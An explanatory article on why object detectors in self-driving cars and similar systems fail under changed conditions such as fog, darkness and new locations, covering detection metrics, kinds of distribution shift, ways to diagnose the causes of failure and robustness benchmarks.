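# Why machine perception fails when conditions change, and what follows for safety

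## How object detectors work and what a change of conditions means

Machine perception is the use of sensors and software to give a machine a description of its surroundings. A self-driving car's perception system turns camera images, radar echoes and laser range measurements into a list of nearby vehicles, people and obstacles. A drone that searches for military vehicles carries a similar system. Most such systems are built around an object detector, a model that marks each object in an image with a box, a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

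An object detector learns from examples, rather than written rules, how to tell a pedestrian from a signpost. Engineers gather images, people draw boxes around the objects in them, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output roughly matches the boxes. The images come from particular places, seasons, times of day and cameras. The detector's accuracy often falls, sometimes sharply, in conditions the images didn't cover, such as fog, darkness, a foreign city or a new sensor.

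### From pixels to boxes

In the definition that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give, a detector takes an image and returns a set of triples $(b, c, s)$: a box $b$ with a position, width and height, a class $c$ from a list that the designers fixed beforehand, and a confidence score $s$. (Detectors that work on laser range data return boxes in space, with seven numbers each: three for the centre, three for the size and one for the heading.)

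A car's front camera captures a frame that shows one pedestrian beside a parked van. The network passes the pixel values through many layers of small filters. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger arrangements such as legs or wheels. The resolution falls along the way, so the output is a coarse grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that summarise the patch of image around it.

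The detector then uses each cell to predict a candidate box and a score for each class. In YOLO26 (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*), a recent member of the widely used YOLO ("you only look once") family, the dense form of the output has 8,400 candidates per image. Nearly all lie on road, sky or wall and score close to zero. A dozen might sit on the pedestrian, each a few pixels from the next, with scores of 0.91, 0.88, 0.74 and so on.

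The next step, called non-maximum suppression, removes these duplicates. The software sorts the candidates by score, keeps the highest, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the highest-scoring candidate that remains. If two people walk close together, they may overlap so much in the image that the software deletes the detection of one of them. Finally, the software discards every detection whose confidence score is below a chosen threshold and passes the rest to the part of the machine that plans and acts.

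Detectors differ mainly in how they generate candidates. R-CNN, from 2014, cut about 2,000 regions out of each image and classified them one at a time, which could take minutes. Its successors learned to propose the regions, and YOLO dropped the separate proposal step. Detectors built on the transformer, a newer type of network, output a fixed number of predictions. Training matches each object to one prediction and labels the rest "no object", so these detectors don't need suppression. YOLO26 by default outputs at most 300 detections without suppression, but it can also produce a dense output that uses suppression and is typically slightly more accurate. All of these designs produce scored boxes and apply a cut-off to the scores.

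Small objects, such as distant pedestrians, can drop out much earlier, during training. Jocher and colleagues point out that in the training scheme of previous YOLO versions, an object narrower than the spacing of the finest grid might contain no grid point, so the network learned nothing from it. YOLO26 works around this by enlarging the boxes of such objects when it assigns grid points to them.

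### Counting the errors

A detection counts as correct when its label is right and its box overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. A box that is the right size but a third of its width too far left scores 0.5, the most common threshold for a correct detection.

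Suppose a set of test images contains 100 pedestrians. The detector reports 100 boxes labelled "pedestrian", of which 90 land on real pedestrians and 10 on signposts and shadows. It therefore missed 10 people and raised 10 false alarms. Recall, the share of real objects that it found, is 90/100 = 0.90. Precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 90/(90 + 10) = 0.90. The two are equal only because there were as many misses as false alarms.

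The number of times a detector correctly reports nothing is undefined, because an image has no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent. Researchers therefore usually express false alarms per image or as a share of all the detector's reports, not as a share of the opportunities for a false alarm. If a detector is said to have "a false alarm rate of 1%", the reader needs to check what the 1% is a share of.

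Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. With a lower threshold, the detector in the example might find 97 of the pedestrians but raise 60 false alarms (recall 0.97, precision 0.62). With a higher one, it might find 70 and raise 2 false alarms (recall 0.70, precision 0.97). Real detectors show the same pattern. *CAppleNet* (2026), a study of a detector for the stem and base of apples, reports precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.80 at a threshold of 0.60, with recall falling to 0.69 at a threshold of 0.70. The researchers chose 0.15 because missing a landmark is worse for their fruit-orienting machine than detecting a spurious one. On another sample of images from the same project, the best balance was near 0.34, so the ideal threshold can move noticeably even when nobody has deliberately changed the conditions.

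How low should a threshold be? Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, make the price explicit. Let $\lambda$ be the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss, and let $p$ be the probability that a given box marks a real object. Keeping the box costs $1-p$ false alarms on average. Discarding it costs $\lambda p$. Keeping is therefore the cheaper choice when

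$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

Someone who considers a false alarm as bad as a missed object keeps boxes that are at least 50% likely to be real. Someone who would accept nine false alarms to avoid missing one pedestrian keeps every box that is more than 10% likely to be real. This rule works only if $p$ is the true probability that a box is real, and a raw confidence score may not be.

Researchers who compare detectors mostly avoid this choice. They rank all detections by confidence, walk down the list, and compute precision and recall at each step. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve, in the notation of *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents:

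$$AP = \int_0^1 \text{Precision}(r)\,dr,$$

where $r$ is recall. Published scores usually average this over all classes, and often over a range of IoU pass marks from 0.5 to 0.95 as well. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100. A score of 57.5 doesn't mean that the model finds 57.5% of the objects. It blends finding, labelling and box placement over every possible threshold.

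A detector in use runs at one threshold, though, and AP doesn't show how many errors it makes there. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) gives the raw counts for orchard photographs at a threshold of 0.05. YOLOv10n found 1,445 apples, missed 66 and raised 745 false alarms. YOLO11n, which did best on the strict measure of box placement, found 20 more apples and raised 175 more false alarms. YOLO11n is better if missing an apple is worse than raising about nine false alarms, and a ranking by AP cannot settle that.

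The trade between missed objects and false alarms can also become much worse when conditions change. Taylor and colleagues tested YOLOv8x, which had been trained on the general photographs in COCO and not on driving footage. They set thresholds meant to limit misses to 20% of the objects in an average image. On BDD100K, a large collection of American driving footage, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night when its threshold had been set on clear days. Thresholds set on night images brought misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, probably too many for any braking system to act on. A detector built for driving would probably do better, but the results show why a threshold tuned for one set of conditions can't be assumed to suit another.

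### The same-distribution assumption

Researchers normally train and test a detector on the assumption that the images it meets in use will come from the same distribution as the images it learned from. They typically gather one pool of labelled images, divide it at random, train on the larger part and score the model on the rest. The held-out images are new to the model but of the same kind as the training images. If the assumption holds, the score is a fair estimate of accuracy in use. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) found that traditional machine learning algorithms and theory assume a single, unchanging distribution and break down when it changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

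Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for the correct answer, that is, the full list of boxes and classes. Distribution shift is then

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x,y).$$

The joint probability can be factored in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and the standard names for kinds of shift indicate which factor has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, $P(x)$, changes, while the right answer for any given image, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. For a road detector, the standard case is fog. A human labeller would draw the same box around a pedestrian, but the pixels look unlike anything in training. Fog no longer fits the definition once it hides the pedestrian completely, because the image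 then doesn't determine the answer, and no detector could get it right from that camera except by luck.

Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, $P(y)$, while each class looks the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease whose symptoms stay constant while its prevalence varies. Label shift can make a detector's reports much less reliable. Suppose a model finds 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of trucks for tanks. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it correctly reports 900 tanks and mistakes 10 trucks for tanks, a precision of 0.99. On a road with 10 tanks and 2,000 trucks, with the same error rates, it correctly reports 9 tanks and mistakes 20 trucks for tanks, so its precision falls to 0.31.

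In concept shift, the correct label for an image changes while the image stays the same, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes. Suppose an army adopts as its uniform a jacket that only farm workers used to wear. An image that would have been correctly labeled "civilian" last month now shows a combatant, and training on more images with the old labels would only reinforce the error. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, because the model had no chance to learn the change and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case of a yes-or-no task whose two labels are swapped, so that a model that was always right is now always wrong on identical inputs.

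A detector may also encounter objects of a class that its training data never contained. The remedies for label shift mostly reweight known classes, so they don't help here, although this could be called label shift from a frequency of zero. A detector whose only classes are cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians can only mislabel a horse-drawn cart or miss it. Open-vocabulary detectors loosen this restriction by accepting class names as text at the time of use. The open-vocabulary version of YOLO26 reaches 40.6 AP in this mode on LVIS, a dataset with far more classes than COCO. In this mode, someone still has to anticipate that a horse-drawn cart might appear and enter its name.

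Most real shifts combine several changes. Winter brings more darkness, fewer cyclists and different clothing at once. Sometimes only the proportions of familiar conditions change, which *Learning Neural Models* lists as sub-population shift. For example, a detector with a recall of 0.90 by day and 0.65 by night has an overall recall of 0.875 on a test set that is one-tenth night images, but 0.775 in a service that runs in the dark half the time.

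These definitions describe what changes, but not whether someone changed it on purpose. Unlike the weather, an opponent looks for the change that harms detection most, such as a net over a vehicle, a painted decoy, or a printed pattern computed to push the confidence score below the threshold. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia et al., 2023) uses "robustness" only for changes that nobody designed to disrupt the system, and classes deliberate ones under security or resilience. The distinction affects what a test can establish. Testers can estimate how often fog occurs and how many objects the detector misses in it, then combine the two into an average. An average is the wrong measure against an opponent, who will pick the worst case within reach and repeat it. Smoke from a burning field and smoke from a grenade therefore require different calculations, even though they may look the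 same in the image.

### What "brittle" means

A brittle system loses performance sharply, and with little warning, after a change that looks minor. Jensen and colleagues write of performance "cliffs" and of systems that are "confidently wrong". A brittle detector's recall might go from 0.90 in dry weather to 0.88 in light rain and 0.30 in heavy rain. If it had fallen to 0.85 and then 0.70 instead, an operator could have seen trouble coming and slowed down. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on autonomous weapons, describes machine-learning models whose performance declines unpredictably and without warning outside the training distribution. A detector gives no warning when it misses an object because it outputs nothing at that spot, just as it would for an empty road.

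A detector can lose accuracy without being brittle, because a change of conditions can make the task harder for any system, even a theoretically optimal one. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues treat robustness as relative and as a matter of degree. A fair test of a detector in fog compares its accuracy with what another detector, or a human looking at the same image, could achieve in the same fog.

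A detector can score highly on a test and still be brittle, mainly because the training and test images are split at random from the same pool. If the pool contains no foggy images, the test doesn't measure performance in fog. If it contains only a few, failures in fog barely change the score. With 20 foggy images among 10,000, a detector that fails on all 20 loses only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy in use can be far lower than the test score suggests. The news report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a US Air Force targeting algorithm that was right about 25% of the time, though it was thought to be right 90% of the time.

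Scores considered excellent in research are low by the standards of safety engineering, even before conditions change. The best vision model in the National Academies report classified 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard object recognition benchmark. George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the study, says in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that researchers may be happy with 95 or 97%, but that in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹". A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so even one failure per million frames would mean a failure roughly every nine hours of driving.

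## Finding the cause when a detector fails in new conditions

A detector that finds 90% of pedestrians on clear days and 45% in fog can have failed for several reasons, which need different repairs. More foggy training images won't help if light from the pedestrian never reached the camera, and a better camera won't help if the network relies on the pavement under the pedestrian. The five causes to consider are a lost signal, a misleading cue, a shift in the numbers inside the network, an accident of training, and a shortage of examples. This order runs roughly from the quickest to check to the slowest. Looking at an image takes a minute, while retraining a network several times may take weeks.

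### A signal that never reached the camera

Fog removes part of the light that travels from an object to the camera. It also scatters daylight into the lens, which lays a grey veil over the scene. The standard model, in the notation of *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), combines the two effects at each pixel $x$:

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

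Here $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $I$ is its brightness in fog, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $d$ is the distance to the object. The transmission $t$ is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, and $\beta$ increases with the density of the fog.

Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the wall just behind it has 120. Both are at about the same distance, so the term with $A$ adds the same amount to each and cancels when we subtract. The difference is 80 in clear air and $80t$ in fog. Fog therefore multiplies contrast by $t$, which shrinks exponentially with distance.

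The value of $\beta$ can be calculated from the visibility $V$, but there are two conventions for defining $V$. Koschmieder, who published the law behind this model in 1924, defined it as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, which gives $\beta \approx 3.9/V$. With a visibility of 200 m, 38% of the contrast then remains at 50 m and 14% at 100 m, so the 80 levels between coat and wall shrink to 30 and 11. The World Meteorological Organization's guide *Measurement of Visibility* uses 5% instead, which gives $\beta \approx 3/V$ and leaves 47% and 22% of the contrast at the same distances. Automatic weather sensors measure the 5% distance, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. Two fog tests "at 200 m" are therefore directly comparable only if they used the same convention.

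A difference of 11 levels is enough to outline a person if the camera's random noise is only a level or two. Software can stretch the contrast back to 80 levels, but this amplifies the noise by the same factor, so it can't recover an outline already lost in the noise.

The model treats $A$ as constant across the image, an assumption that *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) describes as generally valid only by day. At night, much of the veil comes from headlights and street lamps, and it is brightest near them. WMO also advises more care when relating visibility to transmission in rain, snow and blowing sand.

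Darkness and glare also destroy signal. The number of photons that land on a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of the average, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has 1% noise and one that collects 100 has 10%. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs anything that moves. Glare from a low sun or oncoming headlights drives pixels to their maximum value, erasing any detail in that part of the image.

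Other sensors fail at different points, which helps an investigator. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a collection of simulated driving scenes, applies fog to laser range data as well as camera images. Laser light crosses the fog twice, so its strength falls as $e^{-2\beta d}$. At a visibility of 50 m, only about 1% of it remains after a round trip to an object 36 m away, and the simulated sensor returned almost nothing from beyond that range. Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, far larger than a fog droplet, so it passes through nearly unaffected. If radar reports an object where the camera's detector reports nothing, the investigator knows where in the image to look.

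The simplest check is to show the image to people who don't know where the object is. If they find it at once, the signal was there and the cause is in the network. If they can't, the signal may still be present, because software can pick up contrast too faint for the eye. The investigator should then stretch the contrast and show the image again, or measure the contrast against the noise.

### Cues that happened to accompany the object

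Training strengthens a network's response to any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not the pattern belongs to the object. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so grass is a useful sign of a cow, but it is missing when the cow is on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows in both settings. It identified a cow in a pasture with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach photograph, its top five labels included no animal, and for another, the most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

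Their main experiment used camera traps, which are wildlife cameras triggered by movement or heat. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained the network on images from ten cameras, then tested it on images from the same ten on other days and on images from nine cameras not used in training. They kept to one region so that the species would stay the same, and the mix of species in the two test sets was similar, so label shift is an unlikely explanation for the results.

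A classifier given the whole image misidentified the animal 19% of the time at familiar cameras and 41% at new ones. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. A detector's average precision (AP) dropped less, from about 77 to 71.

Cropping the images removes most of the background, and it shrank the gap between familiar and new cameras from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background contributed to the gap. But cropping also helps at any camera because the classifier no longer has to find a small animal in a large picture, and the error on cropped animals still more than doubled at new locations. The cameras also differed in lighting, with some using infrared and others a white flash, and in the typical distances and angles at which animals passed. The experiment therefore shows that a change of location causes errors, but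 only partly separates the reasons. In a follow-up, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attributed failures in entirely new regions to both changed backgrounds and species absent from training. Researchers still use the 2018 images to test geographical shift, as in *WildIng* (2026).

Misleading cues can also be on the object itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and convolutional networks 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose the texture 77.9% of the time. Retraining ResNet-50 on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless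 as a clue, raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%.

For some years, a bias towards texture was the usual explanation for why such networks fail in new conditions, but that explanation needs correcting. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found three flaws in the test behind it. The "texture" images also carried colour and pieces of outline. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so the network received more of it. And the people tested answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

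Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, and 83% when they cut each image into nine tiles and shuffled them, which breaks up the overall outline. With 36 tiles, which also break up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The same network kept 62% when trained with a modern recipe. The original network seems to have depended mostly on local shapes, largely because of how it was trained. Some of the loss may come from the false edges that shuffling creates between tiles.

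How much a network relies on each cue also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that loss of texture reduced performance much more in networks trained on aerial and satellite scenes than in networks trained on everyday photographs. So an investigator can't assume that findings from road images apply to a failing system that uses drone images.

Investigators can use the removal method to diagnose any detector. They can paste the missed object onto a familiar background, or a reliably detected object onto the new one, and check whether the score depends on the object or the background. They can also paint out the object. If the network still reports a boat when only water remains, it was responding to the water.

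### Scores that sink below the threshold

A network can respond to the right features of an object and still miss it, because the size of the response has changed. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which record the average and standard deviation of each feature over the training images. In use, these layers subtract the stored average and divide by the stored standard deviation. When the weather changes, the stored values still describe the training conditions.

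A feature that responds to vertical edges might have a stored average of 4 and spread of 2. A pedestrian in clear air produces a response of 10, which the layer turns into (10 − 4)/2 = 3. In fog that leaves 47% of the contrast, the same pedestrian produces 4.7, which becomes 0.35. If the rest of the network turns 3 into a confidence score of 0.88, it might turn 0.35 into 0.34, and a threshold of 0.5 would discard the detection.

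The edge still produces a response in fog. If the whole scene lay at one distance, fog would have scaled the average and the spread by the same factor of 0.47. Recomputing them from foggy images would then restore the original score, (4.7 − 1.88)/0.94 = 3. Real scenes contain objects at different distances, so recomputing usually restores the score only partly.

To check for this, the investigator lowers the threshold. If boxes appear on the missed objects before they appear on shadows and signposts, the scores have fallen but kept their order. AP depends only on that order, so if all the scores fell this way, the detector would miss many more objects at its old threshold but its AP would stay the same. If AP has fallen too, a new threshold alone can't restore the old performance.

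The available evidence suggests that falling confidence scores are at most a contributing cause of missed detections. In simulated fog, Panwar and colleagues found that the recall of a detector trained on clear images fell from 0.62 in clear air to 0.25 at 50 m visibility, while its precision fell only from 0.81 to 0.69. Either falling scores or a fading signal would produce that pattern, and AP also fell from 0.69 to 0.27. Beery and colleagues show animals that their detector missed in every frame of a sequence. In each example, the highest-scoring box scored below 0.2 and was not on the animal, so a lower threshold would have produced a false alarm first. In night tests by Taylor and colleagues, lowering the threshold reduced misses but caused a great many false alarms, which supports the same conclusion.

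### Equally accurate models that part ways

Because training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, two runs with the same data and code produce different networks. The networks score almost the same on an ordinary test, so engineers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested that habit in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. The fifty networks averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst networks would be about ten points apart on the pixelated images.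 The ordinary scores were of little or no use for predicting which networks would do well on the distorted images.

They call the cause underspecification. Many different networks can be equally accurate on the training data, and the data don't determine which one training produces, just as the equation $x + y = 10$ doesn't determine $x$. If every bus in the training images is yellow and long, a network can rely on colour, length or any mixture of the two and get the same training score. The choice affects accuracy only when the network sees a bus that lacks one of these features, such as a white one.

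Underspecification differs from the case where relying on a bad cue improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Because the marks reflected the doctors' judgment, using them raised accuracy in training, and every run could be expected to learn them. With underspecification, results vary between runs, so an investigator can distinguish the two cases by repeating the training with several seeds. If all the networks fail in the same way, the problem is in the data or the signal. If only some fail, the training did not determine which cues a network would learn.

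The effect also appeared when the camera changed. The same researchers tested ten networks that graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and differed only in the seed of the final training stage. Performance differed more from network to network on a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test. Two of the ten had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

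However, underspecification rarely explains most of a failure. Pixelation lowered the fifty networks' scores by more than 50 points on average, and changing the seed shifted the result by only a few points either way. Underspecification matters in practice when a supplier replaces a detector with a retrained version. Matching the old version's score on the ordinary test doesn't show that the new one will behave the same way in fog, even if the old one passed every fog test.

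### Cases too rare in the training data

The last possible cause is a shortage of training examples. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images that contained about 140,000 cars, 17,000 people, 7,400 trucks and 2,700 buses. On night images, average precision fell by 22–34% for cars, 35–49% for people, and more than 70% for trucks and buses. The classes with the fewest training examples lost the most. The night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so the exact figures for those two classes are unreliable, but their losses were much larger than those for cars.

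New conditions also raise the number of examples that a detector needs. Beery and colleagues plotted the error for each species against its number of training images. By their fitted lines, a species with 500 training images had the same error at familiar cameras as one with 10,000 had at new cameras. The points scatter widely around those lines, so the factor of 20 is rough.

More of the same images may not help. When Beery and colleagues trained a model on a quarter, half and all of the images from each of their ten cameras, its accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras went from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4%. An investigator who suspects a shortage of data should plot accuracy against the number of training images, once adding images from the old conditions and once adding images from the new ones. If accuracy rises only with images from the new conditions, the training data had enough images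 but too little variety.

Theory offers a way to think about how far training in one condition can carry over to another. Call the familiar conditions the source $S$ and the new ones the target $T$. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that, for a model $h$ that answers yes or no,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The left side is the error rate in the new conditions, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$, which an ordinary test measures, is the error rate in the familiar ones.

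The middle term, the divergence, measures how much the clear and foggy images differ, based on how often models in the class $\mathcal{H}$ under consideration disagree with each other. Any two of these models have one rate of disagreement on clear images and another, possibly equal, rate on foggy ones. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of models. If every pair disagrees equally often in both conditions, the term is zero.

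The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class can achieve. It is large when every model in the class does badly on the new images, or when the two conditions require contradictory answers.

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be that best single model. Wherever $h$ is wrong in the new conditions, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

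$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + P_T(h \ne h^*).$$

By the definition of the divergence, the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

The bound on error in new conditions seldom gives a usable number, mainly because of its divergence term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the bound becomes loose whenever a classifier can easily tell source from target, and almost any network can tell a foggy image from a clear one. A flexible class of models will contain two that agree on every clear image and disagree on nearly every foggy one. Half the divergence is then close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of about 100%.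 A detector may still work well in fog, because the bound depends on the worst pair of models in the class, not on the model in use.

The need to estimate the divergence from a finite number of images makes matters worse. In the version that *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017) gives, this adds a term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(4/\delta)}{m}},$$

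where $m$ is the number of images, $v$ measures the flexibility of the model class and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With $v$ and $m$ both at one million, the term exceeds 21, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

The value of $\lambda$ is unavailable for a different reason. Computing it requires labelled images from the new conditions and a search over the entire class of models, which *Multi-Source to Multi-Target Decentralized Federated Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls impractical where data can't be pooled. Anyone who has the labelled images can measure the detector's error on them directly and doesn't need the bound.

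A low error in familiar conditions guarantees a low error in new ones only if the other two terms are also small, and neither term can be estimated from images of the familiar conditions alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that no method that learns only from familiar conditions can guarantee a low error in every possible new condition. Someone therefore has to gather and label images from the new conditions.

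### Separating the causes

With such images, an investigator should change one factor at a time. Published comparisons often change several. Mahin and colleagues trained on one collection of driving images and took all their bad-weather images from another, so the streets and cameras changed along with the weather. Their detectors lost between 0 and 3% of their AP in fog. One of them, Faster R-CNN, scored better on buses in fog than in clear weather, on a fog set with 23 buses. Fog doesn't make buses that much easier to see, so the second collection probably contained larger or nearer ones. Clear-weather images from the second collection would have shown how much of each change came from the collection and how much from the weather.

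Panwar and colleagues avoided this problem by rendering each scene four times, in clear air and in three densities of fog, with every vehicle in the same place. They trained a YOLOv8m detector on clear images and tested it on foggy ones, then on the same foggy images after software had tried to remove the fog. They also tested the detector after retraining it on foggy versions of the same training scenes. YOLOv8m's AP on clear images was 0.692.

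| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Fog removed by the best method | Retrained on fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.559 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

At 100 m visibility, fog cost the detector 0.233, and nothing but the fog had changed. Removing the fog by software won back less than half of that. An investigator who stopped there might conclude that the rest of the signal was lost. Retraining shows otherwise, because a detector that had learned from fog did at least as well as the original did in clear air. The information was in the images, and the original detector couldn't use it. (The small gain over 0.692 may have come from the fog hiding distracting backgrounds, as Panwar and colleagues suggest, or partly from the luck of a training run.)

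At 50 m visibility, the retrained detector still scored 0.045 below the clear-air score, about a tenth of the original loss. This remaining gap is a reasonable first estimate of how much of the loss was due to lost signal. The labels in these scenes include vehicles up to 100 m away, and the farther ones are almost impossible to see at that visibility.

A successful retraining rules out a lost signal, but it can cure any of the other four causes, so it doesn't identify which one was at work. Smaller interventions can narrow it down:

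- Recompute the stored averages and spreads from unlabelled foggy images and leave the rest of the network alone. If AP recovers, the shifted statistics were to blame.
- Swap backgrounds or remove one cue at a time. If the score follows the cue, the network depended on it.
- Repeat the original training with several seeds. If some of the networks cope with fog, the training data left the outcome open.
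- Retrain with increasing numbers of foggy images. A recall that keeps climbing indicates a shortage of examples.

Each comparison needs the same number of training images on both sides, or the extra data alone may produce the gain. It also needs several runs with different random seeds, because a difference smaller than the spread between those runs is not evidence of a real effect.

Real fog isn't available on demand, so most investigators will have to start by adding simulated fog to their own clear images. Panwar and colleagues warn that results from their simulated scenes need checking against real measurements. A fixed camera at a road junction is a cheap way to do that, since it records the same street on clear and foggy days, though the traffic will differ.

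## Testing a detector in weather, light and places it was not trained on

A tester has to find the conditions that make a detector fail before anyone relies on it. The tester scores the detector on labelled images from familiar conditions and on labelled images from new ones, then compares the scores. The difference reflects the effect of the new conditions only if the two sets of images differ little in other ways, such as the size of the objects, the camera or the rules for drawing boxes.

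Testers can obtain foggy test images in three ways. They can add fog to clear images with software, which keeps the street and everyone in it the same, but a detector may react differently to simulated fog than to real fog. They can use photographs taken in fog, though these usually show other streets with other traffic. Or they can run a trial on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian and a fog machine, which combines physical fog with a known layout, but they can stage only a few layouts.

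### Corrupted copies of clean images

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test that researchers still use. It adapts 15 corruptions from a benchmark for image classifiers: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four "weather" effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four "digital" ones (changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five levels of severity, so one photograph yields 75 corrupted copies. All but one of the corruptions leave the objects where they were, so the original labels still apply. The version made from COCO photographs is called COCO-C. Developers are not supposed to train on the 15 corruptions, and the benchmark supplies four others for tuning.

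Let $AP_{c,s}$ be a detector's AP on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average of all 75 values, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides it by the AP on clean images:

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} AP_{c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{AP_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015, scored 36.3 on clean COCO images. Its 75 scores on corrupted copies averaged 18.2, so its rPC was 18.2/36.3, or about 50%. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects, the same design fell from 36.4 to 12.2, an rPC of about 33%. On PASCAL VOC, an older and simpler dataset, it kept 60% of its clean score, though scoring there is less strict about where boxes are placed. Michaelis and colleagues summarized the results as a drop to 30–60% of the original performance.

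Those detectors are now old. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on a training method, gives scores for ordinary versions of several designs, including the more recent YOLOv8s:

| Detector | Clean AP | mPC on COCO-C | rPC | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 17.5 | 47% | 20.1 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 41.1 | 19.3 | 47% | 21.8 |
| YOLOv5s | 39.8 | 19.9 | 50% | 19.9 |
| YOLOv8s | 46.1 | 25.5 | 55% | 20.6 |

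YOLOv8s has the best rPC, but it lost about as many points as Faster R-CNN. It kept a larger share of its score because it started higher. Michaelis and colleagues had found the same pattern when they gave Faster R-CNN larger backbones (the backbone is the part of the network that turns pixels into features): except for blur, corruption lowered every version's score by roughly the same number of points. So a rising rPC doesn't show that newer models resist corruption better. They still perform better on the corrupted images, which may be all that a user cares about.

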